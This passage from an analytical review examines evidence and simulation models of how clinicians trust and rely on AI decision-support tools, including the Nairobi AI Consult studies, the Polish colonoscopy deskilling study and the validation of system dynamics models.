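The combined estimate of 0.201 is larger than all three separate estimates, so it can't be a weighted average of them, although Tajima describes it as a weighted aggregate. It is larger because it also reflects differences between the experiments. Lu and Yin's workers had the least accurate AIs on average and also agreed with them least, and the fit counts this difference as an effect of accuracy. Without their experiment, the estimate drops to 0.094.

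Lu and Yin's low agreement rate may be largely an artefact of their experiment's design. They programmed their AIs to match most people's answers on either 50% or 80% of the first 20 tasks, an average of 65%. Tajima's averages of 0.64 and 0.66 probably include those tasks, because he counts 13,980 trials, or 30 for each of the 466 workers. If they do, they mostly reflect how Lu and Yin built the AIs, and they come largely from before the workers had learned how accurate the AI was.

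The fitted equation explains about a third of the variation among the nine points (R² = 0.34). Tajima estimated the equation's uncertainty by resampling the three experiments 2,000 times, but three experiments can form only ten different combinations. The lower end of the interval, 0.023, is the estimate from Lu and Yin's experiment alone. Tajima acknowledges that the intervals understate the true uncertainty, and recommends using the thresholds to compare types of user and task, not as exact requirements.

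Applying the equation to nurses also requires assuming that online workers can represent novice clinicians and that speed dating is a moderately complex task. The novice's predicted error on a complex task would be 0.22 if Tajima had rated speed dating as highly complex, and 0.30 if he had rated it as simple. Yin and colleagues warned that their results might not extend to doctors making life-or-death decisions.

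### How accurate AI is on complex cases

Tajima estimates that general-purpose language models are about 50% to 70% accurate on complex clinical tasks, and concludes that they are not yet adequate for autonomous use by novice nurses on complex decisions. The range comes from two 2024 papers. One of them, *Use of GPT-4 to diagnose complex clinical cases*, tested a model released in 2023. Several generations of models have appeared since, so the range describes older AI than the tools a hospital would choose from in late 2026.

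Two more recent results were published in 2026. The version of the paper that Tajima submitted in April included a test in which a language model scored 72.0%, but the published version relies on the 2024 papers instead. With a score of 72.0%, the equations predict an error rate of about 25% for a novice on a complex task. In Cusacovich and colleagues' deliberately difficult consultations, the AI's first diagnosis was right 61% of the time when it was hidden from the physicians.

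Both results are close to the upper part of Tajima's range, but they come from different tasks and don't show what the newest models can do. The conclusion about novices depends heavily on the AI's accuracy. The predicted error for a novice on a complex task falls to 14% at an accuracy of 0.85 and to 5% at 0.95, well within the 10% target. A hospital would need to test the particular tool on its own cases before using either figure.

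It would also need separate results for simple and complex cases. The simulation varies accuracy and complexity independently, as if a tool could be equally accurate on both kinds of case. Suppose a tool is correct on 95% of simple cases and 70% of complex ones, and four in five cases are simple. Its overall accuracy is then 90%. A manager who looked up 90% accuracy in Tajima's results would expect novices to make errors on 9% of complex cases, but the same equations predict 26% if she enters the tool's 70% accuracy on those cases.

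### No busy shifts and no second day

Neither equation includes workload, and Tajima lists time pressure among the missing influences. Adding a workload term to the reliance equation would not be enough, because a model with a single reliance rate for right and wrong advice would miss most of the harm from a busy shift. In the earlier example of acceptance by default, a busy doctor follows 72% of wrong advice instead of 18%, and slightly less of the right advice. If the tool is right 70% of the time, her overall reliance rises only from 0.74 to 0.86. Under Tajima's formula, error would rise from 22% to 26%, while the share of decisions in which she follows wrong advice would rise from 5% to 22%.

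The simulation also leaves out trust and any change over time. Every trial is independent, so a nurse who has just followed bad advice is as likely to follow the next recommendation as one who has not. Experience in the model means years of clinical work, not time spent with the tool, so two nurses with ten years of clinical work have the same predicted reliance even if one is new to the tool and the other has used it daily for months. The speed-dating workers, however, changed how much they relied on their AI after feedback on just 20 cases.

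## How clinicians' use of AI tools changes over months of practice

Once an AI tool becomes part of the job, colleagues talk about it, developers fix it, managers set targets for it, and clinicians may get better or worse at working without it. Any of these can change how often clinicians follow its advice, and an experiment that lasts an afternoon can't show those changes. Duke's staff said they used the readmission score less over time, while a computer log showed that clinicians in a network of clinics in Nairobi responded more to an AI tool over eleven weeks.

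### Red alerts in Nairobi

Penda Health's clinics in and around Nairobi rely mainly on clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's supervised internship. The clinics use a tool called AI Consult, in which OpenAI's GPT-4o reviews the patient's record each time the clinician finishes a section. A green tick means no concern, and a yellow bell marks advice that the clinician can open or ignore. Clinicians must acknowledge a red alert before continuing, but they don't have to change their decision.

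*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied nearly 40,000 visits at 15 of Penda's clinics between 30 January and 18 April 2025. Penda had randomly chosen half its clinicians to receive the AI tool, and the analysis covered 57 clinicians who had it and 49 who didn't. For those without it, the software ran silently and logged the alerts it would have shown. The researchers came from Penda and OpenAI, and OpenAI paid for the study.

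An earlier version of AI Consult gave advice only on request, and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. The new version reviewed every visit automatically, so its usage rate could not measure reliance. Penda's managers instead tracked the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the tool's last rating of any part of the record was red.

| | Clinicians with the tool, start → end | Clinicians without it |
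|---|---|---|
| First verdict on some part of the record was red | 45% → 35% | Steady at 45–50% |
| Last verdict on some part of the record was red | 35–40% → 20% | Steady at about 40% |

In the first month, clinicians who saw the alerts left almost as many visits in red as those who didn't, partly for reasons unrelated to trust. The software slowed down when many people used it at once, and red alerts did not always appear. Some clinicians also wrote their notes late, so the advice arrived after the patient had gone to collect medicine.

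During February, engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds and adjusted the alerts in response to complaints. In March, Penda began what it called active deployment. Managers coached clinicians to write their notes during the visit, and a respected colleague in each clinic encouraged the others. Each clinician also learned her own left-in-red rate and how she ranked among her peers.

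The rate stayed flat in the comparison group, so a change of season or patients is unlikely to explain the fall. But within a few weeks, the software got faster, the alerts improved, coaching and rankings began, and clinicians became more familiar with the tool, so the study can't show which of these changes mattered. Penda could have tested the effect of the rankings by introducing them in some clinics a month before the others.

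The left-in-red rate fell partly because clinicians triggered fewer red alerts to begin with, and partly because they resolved more of those they got. If they had kept resolving the same proportion, the drop in red first verdicts from 45% to 35% would have lowered the left-in-red rate to about 29%. The further fall to 20% would then reflect a greater response to alerts. About half of the apparent growth in reliance may therefore be due to clinicians needing less correction, though this split is rough because a section can also turn red later in the visit.

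Clinicians who are ranked on a measure have a reason to improve their score, and they can clear a red alert either by changing the treatment or by adding a sentence that meets the software's criteria. Longer notes don't seem to explain the fall in red alerts, since notes grew by about 100 characters in the group with the tool and about 90 in the group without it. Clinicians could still have learned which words clear an alert.

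Independent physicians who reviewed a sample of visits found no serious treatment error in 32% of those that ended with the treatment section in red. A clinician who clears every red alert is therefore probably making some changes that her patients don't need, so a left-in-red rate of zero isn't the right target. By the end of the study, the tenth of clinicians with the lowest rates had reached zero, down from 20% or less at the start. Among clinicians with the highest rates, the rate rose again towards the end, and Korom and colleagues suspect that these clinicians had lost interest.

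Care seems to have improved as well. Clinicians with the tool made 4% fewer treatment errors than those without it in the first month and 13% fewer from March onwards. The two estimates differ by about 1.8 standard errors, so chance could still explain the change. Better notes could also explain some of it, because the reviewers judged care from the written notes, which the tool prompts clinicians to improve. Patients were about equally likely to say afterwards that they felt no better, whether or not their clinician had the tool.

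### What the Nairobi log leaves out

The log recorded how clinicians responded to alerts, but not how much they trusted the tool. Korom and colleagues surveyed the clinicians only at the end, when all 36 respondents with the tool said it improved their care. Another 21 clinicians with the tool did not respond, and they may have liked it less. The closest thing to a record of attitudes over time is the clinicians' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The share of negative ratings fell from about 13% in the first two weeks to between 4% and 7% afterwards, but Penda was rewriting the tool's instructions in those same weeks.

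Interviews capture attitudes better but don't show what people do. In *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* (Abu Assab, Al Bahar and colleagues, 2026), 22 health professionals said that their trust in AI would depend on local testing, transparency, their institution's endorsement and clear accountability. Penda had tested its tool locally and its managers endorsed it, so its clinicians may well have come to trust it more. They may also have followed more alerts simply because their managers were counting how many they followed.

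The log also does not record how busy a clinician was when each alert appeared. The median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it, which suggests that the tool added work. For a clinician who sees 20 patients in a shift, that would add more than an hour. The gap was widest in visits where the tool ran many times, which probably include the more complicated cases.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of almost the same tool. The trial began four days after the first study ended, ran from 22 April to 16 July 2025 with 103 clinical officers, and added no incentives to use the tool. The median visit lasted 11 minutes with or without it. Clinicians may have become quicker at handling the advice, or the two studies may have timed visits differently.

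An expert panel in the trial reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel judged only 284 of the 1,000 decisions to be justified. Clinicians departed from the advice in 805 cases, so by the panel's judgment at least 521 of those departures were unjustified. Because so little of the advice was bad, most of these must be under-reliance.

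The two studies count adherence differently, so they don't show that clinicians lapsed once the rankings stopped. A clinician who follows part of the advice may turn a red alert yellow, which counts as a success in the first study and as partial adherence in the second. Penda also kept up its regular audits and feedback during the trial. A single adherence rate can't show whether clinicians were following more alerts in July than in April.

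Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of those whose clinician did not, with no clear difference after adjustment. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that uneven engagement with the tool may have weakened its effect.

### Who checks the advice

Neither Nairobi study recorded whether clinicians checked an alert before acting on it. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* recorded checking, but only in sessions of 60 to 75 minutes. Sixteen clinicians in nephrology and obstetrics each judged ten real past cases, five with an AI risk forecast and five without. The researchers counted how often each person inspected points on the patient's risk curve, paged through the list of risk factors or compared the two views.

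| | Senior clinicians | Junior clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections of the risk curve (average) | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| Paging through risk factors (average) | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| Seconds per case, without AI → with AI | 114 → 132 | 111 → 75 |
| Correct answers, without AI → with AI | 14 → 20 of 25 | 11 → 9 of 15 |
| Trust in the tool (1 to 7) | 5.4 | 4.9 |

Senior clinicians spent longer on each case with the tool than juniors did and checked more of its evidence. The researchers describe the seniors as challenging the AI's reasoning and the juniors as using it to organise their own. They warn that juniors may come to accept the tool's output without testing it.

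The seniors reported slightly more trust and also did more checking. If trust simply replaced checking, they would have checked less. Confident specialists may trust a tool because they can check it quickly. But the difference in trust is small, and participants reported their trust only once, after all their cases.

These groups are very small. Screen recordings were available for nine seniors and three juniors, and the answers come from five seniors and three juniors at one hospital. Two more correct answers would have removed the juniors' apparent loss. The junior and senior labels are also doubtful, because the paper defines juniors as having up to five years' experience, and only one of the eight participants from that hospital had so little.

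The study compares clinicians at different career stages rather than following the same clinicians over time. Today's senior clinicians learned their specialty without AI decision support, so juniors who train with it may not develop the same habit of checking.

### The skill loop

Reliance can weaken a clinician's skill because she gets less practice at working without the tool:

reliance → (−) unaided practice → (+) unaided skill → (−) reliance

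This loop is reinforcing, but it need not end in total dependence. Let S be a clinician's skill on a scale from 0 to 1, and R the share of cases in which she leans on the tool. Suppose that each month:

change in S = 0.45 × (1 − R) × (1 − S) − 0.05 × S

In the model, a clinician's skill depends on how much she gains from unaided practice and how much she forgets. Her skill settles at 0.90 if she works without a tool and at 0.82 if she relies on one in half her cases.

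In the next version of the model, reliance grows as skill falls, according to R = 1.4 − S, up to a maximum of 1. An expert with a skill of 0.90 again starts by relying on the tool in half her cases. As her skill falls, she relies on it more, so she loses more skill than she would if her reliance stayed fixed, but her skill levels off at 0.77. A trainee who starts below about 0.52 relies on the tool so often that she forgets faster than she learns, though she would have reached 0.90 without it.

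These numbers are invented. The trap for the trainee depends on how steeply her reliance on the tool rises as her skill falls, and it does not occur if she relies on the tool in a fixed half of her cases. The example still shows why a study of experienced clinicians could miss the worst effects.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The best-known clinical evidence for skill loss comes from four endoscopy centres in Poland. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 specialists who had begun using software that marks possible polyps on screen during the examination. They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

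The centres introduced the AI software in late 2021. It then switched on or off automatically depending on the date, so doctors still did some colonoscopies without it. Budzyń and colleagues compared 795 colonoscopies from about three months before the introduction with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. They excluded the first 100 procedures at each centre after the introduction.

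| Centre | Before AI arrived | After, with AI switched off | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% | −8.4 |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% | −0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% | −12.1 |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% | −3.8 |
| All | 28.4% | 22.4% | −6.0 |

The overall fall was statistically significant, and it remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. Healthcare in Europe quoted Omer Ahmad of University College London, who was not involved in the study, as calling it the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling.

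Lost skill probably doesn't explain all of the fall. The two centres with the highest starting rates had the largest drops, which Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge could be regression to the mean, in which an unusually good period is followed by a more ordinary one. Without Centre 3, the rate falls from 24.7% to 20.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. Five of the 19 doctors, all women, account for most of the change. Their rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%.

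The patients may have changed too. Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, midway through the later period. The centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, and diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, including those with AI. Patients who had been waiting may have had fewer adenomas. Adjusting for age and sex would only partly correct for this, and the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of the patients.

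The results with AI switched on make it more plausible that the patients had changed. With it on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies, also below the 28.4% they found before the software arrived. In randomised trials, similar software raised the detection rate by about 8 percentage points. If the doctors had lost some skill but the patients had not changed, the software should have made up for much of the loss. Chance could also explain the shortfall, since the adjusted difference was not statistically significant.

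Budzyń and colleagues instead suggest, based on the same numbers, that earlier trials exaggerated the benefit of AI because the doctors in those trials had become worse at working without it. That is possible, but testing it would require a comparison group of doctors who never used AI, and the Polish study had none.

Workload is another possible cause. The doctors may have rushed the extra procedures, although these partly replaced screening colonoscopies that the study didn't count. The researchers had no data on how long the doctors took to withdraw the instrument, which is when they search for polyps. Those times would have helped to show whether they rushed.

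### Lost skill or lost attention

Three months also seems too short for these doctors to forget how to spot a polyp. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and in the later period the study recorded an average of 39 per doctor with AI and 34 without. Budzyń and colleagues argue that the skills of such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in so short a time. They use this argument to dismiss other trends over the period, but it is an equally good reason to doubt rapid deskilling.

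Their proposed explanation is closer to a loss of attention. They suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without it. In an experiment they cite, doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when the software was helping them. Attention could lapse within weeks, and could return quickly if the software were withdrawn.

The study tested only part of the skill loop. It measured what doctors found without AI, but not how much they trusted the software, how often they followed its marks or whether the weaker performers came to rely on it more. Küper and colleagues found that less experienced dermatologists relied on AI slightly more, which gives some indirect support for the idea that weaker performers come to rely on it more, but they compared different dermatologists rather than tracking changes in the same ones.

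In Nairobi, clinicians seem to have learned from their tool. Their first attempts drew fewer red alerts as the weeks passed, while those of colleagues without the tool did not improve. Korom and colleagues interpret this as a gain in skill, and Duke's case managers described something similar when they learned from red flags which questions to ask. This would create a balancing loop, because a clinician who learns from corrections needs fewer of them:

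reliance → (+) corrections taken in → (+) unaided skill → (−) reliance

The timing of the advice may decide which loop is stronger. AI Consult comments after the clinician has written down her findings or plan, so she has to think first. Polyp software marks the screen while the doctor is still searching, so it may find the polyp before she does. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two tools also support different kinds of work and came with different amounts of coaching. The Nairobi clinicians also never had to work with the tool switched off, so their better first attempts may partly reflect knowing what it would flag.

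Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which the same doctors work for a period with AI and a period without it, in random order. Such a trial could distinguish lost attention from lost skill if the periods without AI lasted months rather than single days. If detection rates recovered within a week, that would suggest doctors had become less attentive, while a slow recovery over months of working without AI would suggest they had lost skill. If the rates never fell, that would suggest that the Polish patients had changed rather than their doctors.

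## Testing simulated trust against clinicians' behaviour

Crossover trials would test a claim about clinicians directly. Testing a simulation of clinicians is less straightforward.

System dynamics modellers have debated for decades how to validate their models. Sterman (1983), in *Appropriate Summary Statistics for Evaluating the Historical Fit of System Dynamics Models*, argued that no single test can establish a model's validity and that confidence has to come from many different ones. Forrester and Senge had proposed 17 tests in 1980, which *Levels of Confidence in System Dynamics Modeling*, a guide for people who model critical infrastructure, sorts into three groups. Barlas (1994), in *Model Validation in System Dynamics*, recommended that modellers examine the structure first, then run the model in ways that would expose structural faults, and only then compare its output with observed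 patterns. The order matters because a model with the wrong causes can still reproduce those patterns. In *Formal aspects of model validity and validation in system dynamics* (1996), Barlas complained that the field had put little explicit effort into validation.

### Six tests and what they would need

A structure test compares each equation with what is known about how people decide. SimClinician, a simulation of psychologists who review an AI's ratings of depression and post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), has an obvious weakness on this test because a simulated psychologist who raises the AI's ratings raises both scores by one step. A real psychologist might think that only the depression score is too low.

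The boundary test checks whether the model leaves out something that would change its conclusions. Kuhlberg and colleagues made this easier to judge by listing what their model of patients' trust calculates, what it takes as given (such as insurance coverage) and what it excludes (such as the quality of treatment). To test a model of clinicians' trust in AI, a modeller would add a missing influence and see whether the conclusions change. For example, adding wasted time to the small model described earlier reversed the effect of workload on trust.

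To test a parameter, researchers have to measure it separately from the outcome that the model predicts. They can measure how much trust drops after an error by asking clinicians to rate a tool just before and just after they discover one. The Duke model's "required evidence" is harder to measure because few doctors could say how many readmissions a score would have to prevent each month for them to consider it a success.

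Extreme conditions are easy to test because they need no data. In the nursing model, a novice on a complex task follows the AI 67% of the time even when it is always wrong. On a simple task, a nurse with 40 years' experience never follows an AI that is right half the time, and follows a perfect one only 27% of the time. Tajima warns against using the equation outside the accuracy levels he simulated, and his simulated nurses have ten years' experience at most. But hospitals employ nurses with 40 years' experience, and modelling them would need a different equation.

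The test most people think of first is comparing a model's output with observed behaviour. *Summary of Confidence Building Tests*, from a modelling textbook, lists the size, shape and timing of changes as things to compare. For trust, this would require ratings from the same clinicians over many cases. Tajima's equation has a typical error of 5.4 percentage points on the nine data points used to fit it. These data points are close together, so predicting the same reliance for everyone would give a typical error of only about 6.6 percentage points.

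Modellers disagree about how much such comparisons are worth. Featherston and Doolan, in *A Critical Review of the Criticisms of System Dynamics*, count this disagreement among the pertinent criticisms of the field. Kuhlberg and colleagues caution that historical data may contain the same bias that a model is meant to explain. Similarly, hospital records contain the errors that clinicians noticed, so a model could match the records perfectly and still be wrong about how many errors clinicians miss.

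The hardest test of a model is to predict data that were not used to fit it. Tajima refitted his equation leaving out each of the three speed-dating experiments in turn, and reports how this changed the effect of accuracy on reliance. Each refit could also be used to predict the omitted experiment. A rough calculation from the published averages shows that the equation, if fitted only to Yin and colleagues' two experiments, would predict that Lu and Yin's workers agreed with the AI about 77% of the time at the lower accuracy and 80% at the higher. They actually agreed 64% and 66% of the time, so the predictions are about 13 points too high, although the way Lu and Yin programmed their AIs probably explains part of the gap.

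### The three models compared

The trust model published in *IEEE Access* by Shamszare, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *Conceptualizing Clinicians’ Trust in Artificial Intelligence as a Function of Their Expertise*, the Duke model and the nursing model share few variables:

| | Trust model (Shamszare and colleagues) | Duke model (Sperber and colleagues) | Nursing model (Tajima) |
|---|---|---|---|
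| **What it simulates** | Clinicians' trust in AI | Interest in a readmission score and use of it | Reliance on AI advice and the resulting errors |
| **Where it comes from** | Links from earlier research, run on hypothetical scenarios | Links from staff workshops, with values the modellers chose | Two values fitted to online workers' choices and four assumed |
| **Data from clinicians** | No records of clinicians at work | Workshop discussions, but no records of use | None used in fitting |
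| **Workload** | Lowers trust, mainly on complex tasks | Appears only as the institution's conflicting priorities | Left out |
| **Difficulty** | Lowers trust | Left out | Raises reliance, by assumption |
| **Time** | Trust evolves | Interest, training and use change from month to month | Left out, since every decision is independent |
| **Tests passed** | Some agreement with other research, though research also supplied its links | Staff reviewed the diagram, and the equations follow its logic | Main thresholds change little if the equation has a different shape or the assumed values change by 20% |

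None of the three models has predicted how a new group of clinicians would behave. Sperber and colleagues call their simulation an "internal validity test", but a model could pass such a test even if the staff were wrong about why they stopped using the score. The Duke model passes only in part, because use of the score levels off in its runs instead of declining.

The researchers plan to test the model in other settings. Before that, they could fit it to one year of Duke's records and use it to predict the next year's. But the software probably doesn't log when a doctor glances at the coloured score, so they might have to count something else, such as extra follow-up visits for patients flagged in red.

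### Trust falls and reliance rises

As cases get harder, Shamszare and colleagues' simulated clinicians trust AI less, while Tajima's simulated nurses rely on it more. A hospital that treated trust and reliance as the same thing would conclude from the first model that clinicians with hard cases are likely to ignore good advice, and from the second that they are likely to follow bad advice.

Both results can be true because a hard case lowers a clinician's confidence in herself as well as her trust in the AI, and her lower self-confidence makes her more likely to follow the AI's advice.

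Difficulty seems to have only a weak effect on reliance through trust. In the experiment by Choudhury and colleagues, trust was about 0.26 standard deviations lower on cases that participants rated as harder. Among Küper and colleagues' dermatologists, trust explained about 6% of the variance in how much weight they gave the advice, a correlation of about 0.24. Multiplying 0.26 by 0.24 suggests that the loss of trust on hard cases would lower reliance by only about 0.06 standard deviations. If the other effect raised reliance by even slightly more than this, reliance would rise overall. This is a rough estimate because it combines results from two different tasks and assumes that differences between dermatologists show what happens when one clinician's trust changes.

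None of these studies measured how complexity affects reliance, so Tajima had to assume that complexity raises it. Under the opposite assumption, the model predicts that novices using an AI with 70% accuracy make fewer errors on complex tasks (14%) than on simple ones (18%). The conclusion that novices doing complex tasks need the most accurate AI therefore depends on Tajima's assumption.

Studies of clinicians provide some evidence that diagnostic difficulty lowers trust in AI. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, the share of clinicians who said they would trust AI fell from 75% for stable ward patients to 47% for deteriorating ones and 44% for emergency patients without a clear diagnosis. The less stable patients may be harder to diagnose, but they are also in more danger, and the survey can't separate the effects of difficulty and danger.

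The distinction between trust and reliance therefore makes the models compatible without showing that either model is right. It also lets a modeller explain a rise, a fall or no change in reliance on hard cases by choosing a suitable size for the second effect, as long as that effect is unmeasured.

Choudhury and colleagues' existing data could narrow the possibilities. Participants rated 697 of the 1,428 cases as moderately difficult or harder, and nearly all of these have an accept-or-reject decision. Comparing acceptance rates between these cases and the other 731 would show whether reliance rose or fell as trust declined. It wouldn't show whether self-doubt about a particular patient's diagnosis explained the change, because the study measured nurses' self-confidence only once, with general statements such as "I feel positive and energized about life".

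### 480,000 decisions and no psychologists

Cenacchi and colleagues built SimClinician to let researchers test screen designs before recruiting psychologists. An AI rates depression from 0 to 4 and PTSD from 0 to 2 in 276 recorded clinical interviews. A simulated psychologist then accepts, raises or lowers the ratings, or defers the decision. Cenacchi and colleagues tested 48 combinations of screen design, time limit and decision policy, with 10,000 simulated cases in each. The simulated psychologists accepted the AI's ratings 22.9 percentage points more often when they had to confirm an override with an extra click.

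The program's rule for overrides means the click can't lower acceptance. It calculates a probability for each response and draws a response at random. If the program draws an override whose probability is below a set threshold, it replaces the override with an acceptance. It never replaces an acceptance with an override.

The size of the increase depends on the threshold. Suppose a psychologist has a 62.5% chance of accepting a rating and a 37.5% chance of raising it. The extra click changes nothing if the threshold is 0.30, but at 0.40 the program replaces every override with an acceptance, and the acceptance rate rises to 100%. A modeller could get almost any increase by moving the threshold, and only observing real psychologists could show which value is realistic.

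With 240,000 simulated decisions on each side of the comparison, random error in the acceptance rates is at most about 0.2 percentage points. But this precision applies to the program's behaviour, and simulating another million decisions would provide no more evidence about psychologists. The simulation also added no patients, because it reused each interview about 1,700 times.

A small experiment would be more informative. If the extra click really raised acceptance from, say, 60% to 83%, an experiment with about 60 psychologists in each of two groups would have an 80% chance of detecting the increase, even if each psychologist made only one decision.

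The decision policy had a larger effect than the click. Simulated psychologists who tended to err on the side of safety accepted about 94% of ratings, while those who tried to avoid escalating care accepted about 39%. The modellers wrote both policies, and the results don't show which one is closer to practice in a real clinic.

It is also unclear whether higher acceptance would be good. The rule uses the AI's ratings but not the patient's true condition, so a simulated psychologist can't recognise a wrong rating. The extra click would make her accept more wrong ratings as well as more right ones. The reported timing, in which 95% of decisions took no more than about 139 milliseconds, measures the software's speed, since a psychologist would take longer than that just to read the question. It therefore doesn't support Cenacchi and colleagues' claim that the click barely slows the work.

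### Different causes of the same trust curve

Even a model that matches real trust ratings may have the wrong causes in it. In the simple updating rule, with a for the gain after a good experience, b for the loss after a bad one and q for the chance of a bad one, the average change in trust per case is:

(1 − q) × a × (1 − T) − q × b × T

The average curve therefore depends only on two products, (1 − q) × a and q × b. Three unknown numbers produce two observable quantities, so many different combinations give exactly the same curve. Here are two invented doctors who both start with trust of 0.90:

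| | First doctor | Second doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a bad experience (q) | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Gain after a good experience (a) | 0.050 | 0.064 |
| Loss after a bad experience (b) | 0.200 | 0.067 |
| Average trust after 10 cases | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Average trust after 50 cases | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Long-run average trust | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Trust after one bad experience, starting from 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.65 |

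One doctor may have few bad experiences with an AI tool and react strongly to each, while another has three times as many and reacts mildly. A hospital that saw only the average trust curve couldn't tell whether its staff often had bad experiences with the tool or were unusually sensitive to mistakes, and the two problems call for different remedies. The hospital would need to know when each doctor noticed an error and how much her trust fell afterwards, which more averages wouldn't show.

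The shape of an equation can be just as hard to determine. Tajima fitted a straight line, an S-shaped curve and a curve that levels off to his nine data points, and all three fitted about equally well. The choice of shape changed his accuracy thresholds for novices on complex tasks by less than two percentage points. But the nine points aren't enough to determine which shape would be right for a tool whose accuracy is outside their range.

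### An experiment that could decide between the models

Choudhury and colleagues' experiment has several features of a decisive study, including known AI errors and records of both trust and acceptance. But the researchers did not vary the cases, the order of errors and the time limit independently, or register their predictions in advance. They recommend that future studies vary the three factors independently and record missing answers separately from rejections.

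A better study could give each clinician 40 cases, with 10 in each of four conditions that combine easy or hard cases with a light or heavy workload. A separate group of clinicians would first diagnose all the cases without AI to establish how hard each one is. The AI would be wrong in 2 of the 10 cases in each condition, and the researchers would rotate which cases these were. They would create the heavy workload with interruptions and a queue of waiting patients, since a countdown on a single case is a different kind of pressure.

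For each case, the clinician would give a diagnosis and say how confident she was, then see the tool's advice. The software would log which test results she opened before her final decision. After every few cases, she would rate her trust in the tool separately for easy and hard cases, and say whether she had noticed any errors. Half the clinicians would learn the true diagnosis after each case, and the other half would not, as is common in hospitals. Writing down a first diagnosis may make people more reluctant to change it, so a random subgroup should skip that step.

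The researchers would also have to decide in advance how to measure reliance. Suppose each case has two possible answers, clinicians answer 95% of easy cases and 60% of hard ones correctly, and the AI answers 80% of both correctly. Clinicians who ignored the AI would still agree with it on about 77% of easy cases and 56% of hard ones. Agreement could therefore be lower on hard cases even if clinicians switched to the AI's answer more often. Measuring the switching rate, separately for right and wrong advice, would avoid mistaking this lower agreement for lower reliance.

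The predictions to publish beforehand could include these:

| Claim | Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Shamszare and colleagues' trust model | A heavy load lowers trust on hard cases but hardly on easy ones | Trust on hard cases stays level or rises under a heavy load |
| Tajima's nursing model | Novices follow an AI with 80% accuracy 28 percentage points more often on complex tasks than on simple ones | Novices follow it equally often or less often on complex tasks |
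| Acceptance by default | Clinicians check less under a heavy load and follow much more of the wrong advice | Clinicians check less but mainly reject more of the right advice |
| Self-confidence explains the conflict over difficulty | On hard cases, trust falls, confidence falls further and switching rises | Switching rises among clinicians whose confidence did not fall |

The study would need to be larger than those done so far. Suppose a heavy load makes clinicians follow 35% of wrong advice on hard cases instead of 20%, and has no effect on easy cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting that the effect of load differs between hard and easy cases, the study would need about 250 wrong recommendations in each condition. With two per clinician in each condition, that means 125 clinicians and 5,000 decisions. The number needed would probably be somewhat higher, because answers from one clinician,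 or about one case, tend to resemble each other.

Modellers could fit their equations to data from half of the clinicians and predict how the other half behave. A useful model should do better than a simple guess, such as that each clinician will keep following advice as often as she has so far. Testing the Duke model would still require months of field records.

### Uses for an untested model

An untested model can still show that an argument has a gap. Running the equations for the Duke diagram shows that its loops don't by themselves cause use of the score to decline, which is easy to miss from the diagram alone. Tajima's joint model likewise shows that clinicians' own mistakes set a minimum error rate.

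A model can also help researchers decide what to measure. At Duke, it would be sensible to study the required evidence first, since the simulated outcome depends so heavily on it. *All models are wrong* (Sterman, 2002) describes system dynamics as a way to find policies with lasting effects and avoid self-defeating ones. Researchers can use an untested model to find possible policies for a trial, such as showing staff the results of their work.

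Building a model may change the question it is meant to answer. Kuhlberg and colleagues began with a graph of an algorithm's accuracy over time. Before anyone had run a simulation, the community participants replaced accuracy with the share of sick people who receive effective treatment, because they cared more about what happened to patients.

SimClinician is useful for testing software. Its automated trials press the same buttons that a psychologist would, so they can find a broken control or a missing log entry before a study begins. The simulated people do not have to behave like real ones for this, but they would have to if the simulation were used to set a minimum accuracy for a hospital's AI or to predict how many clinicians will follow its advice.
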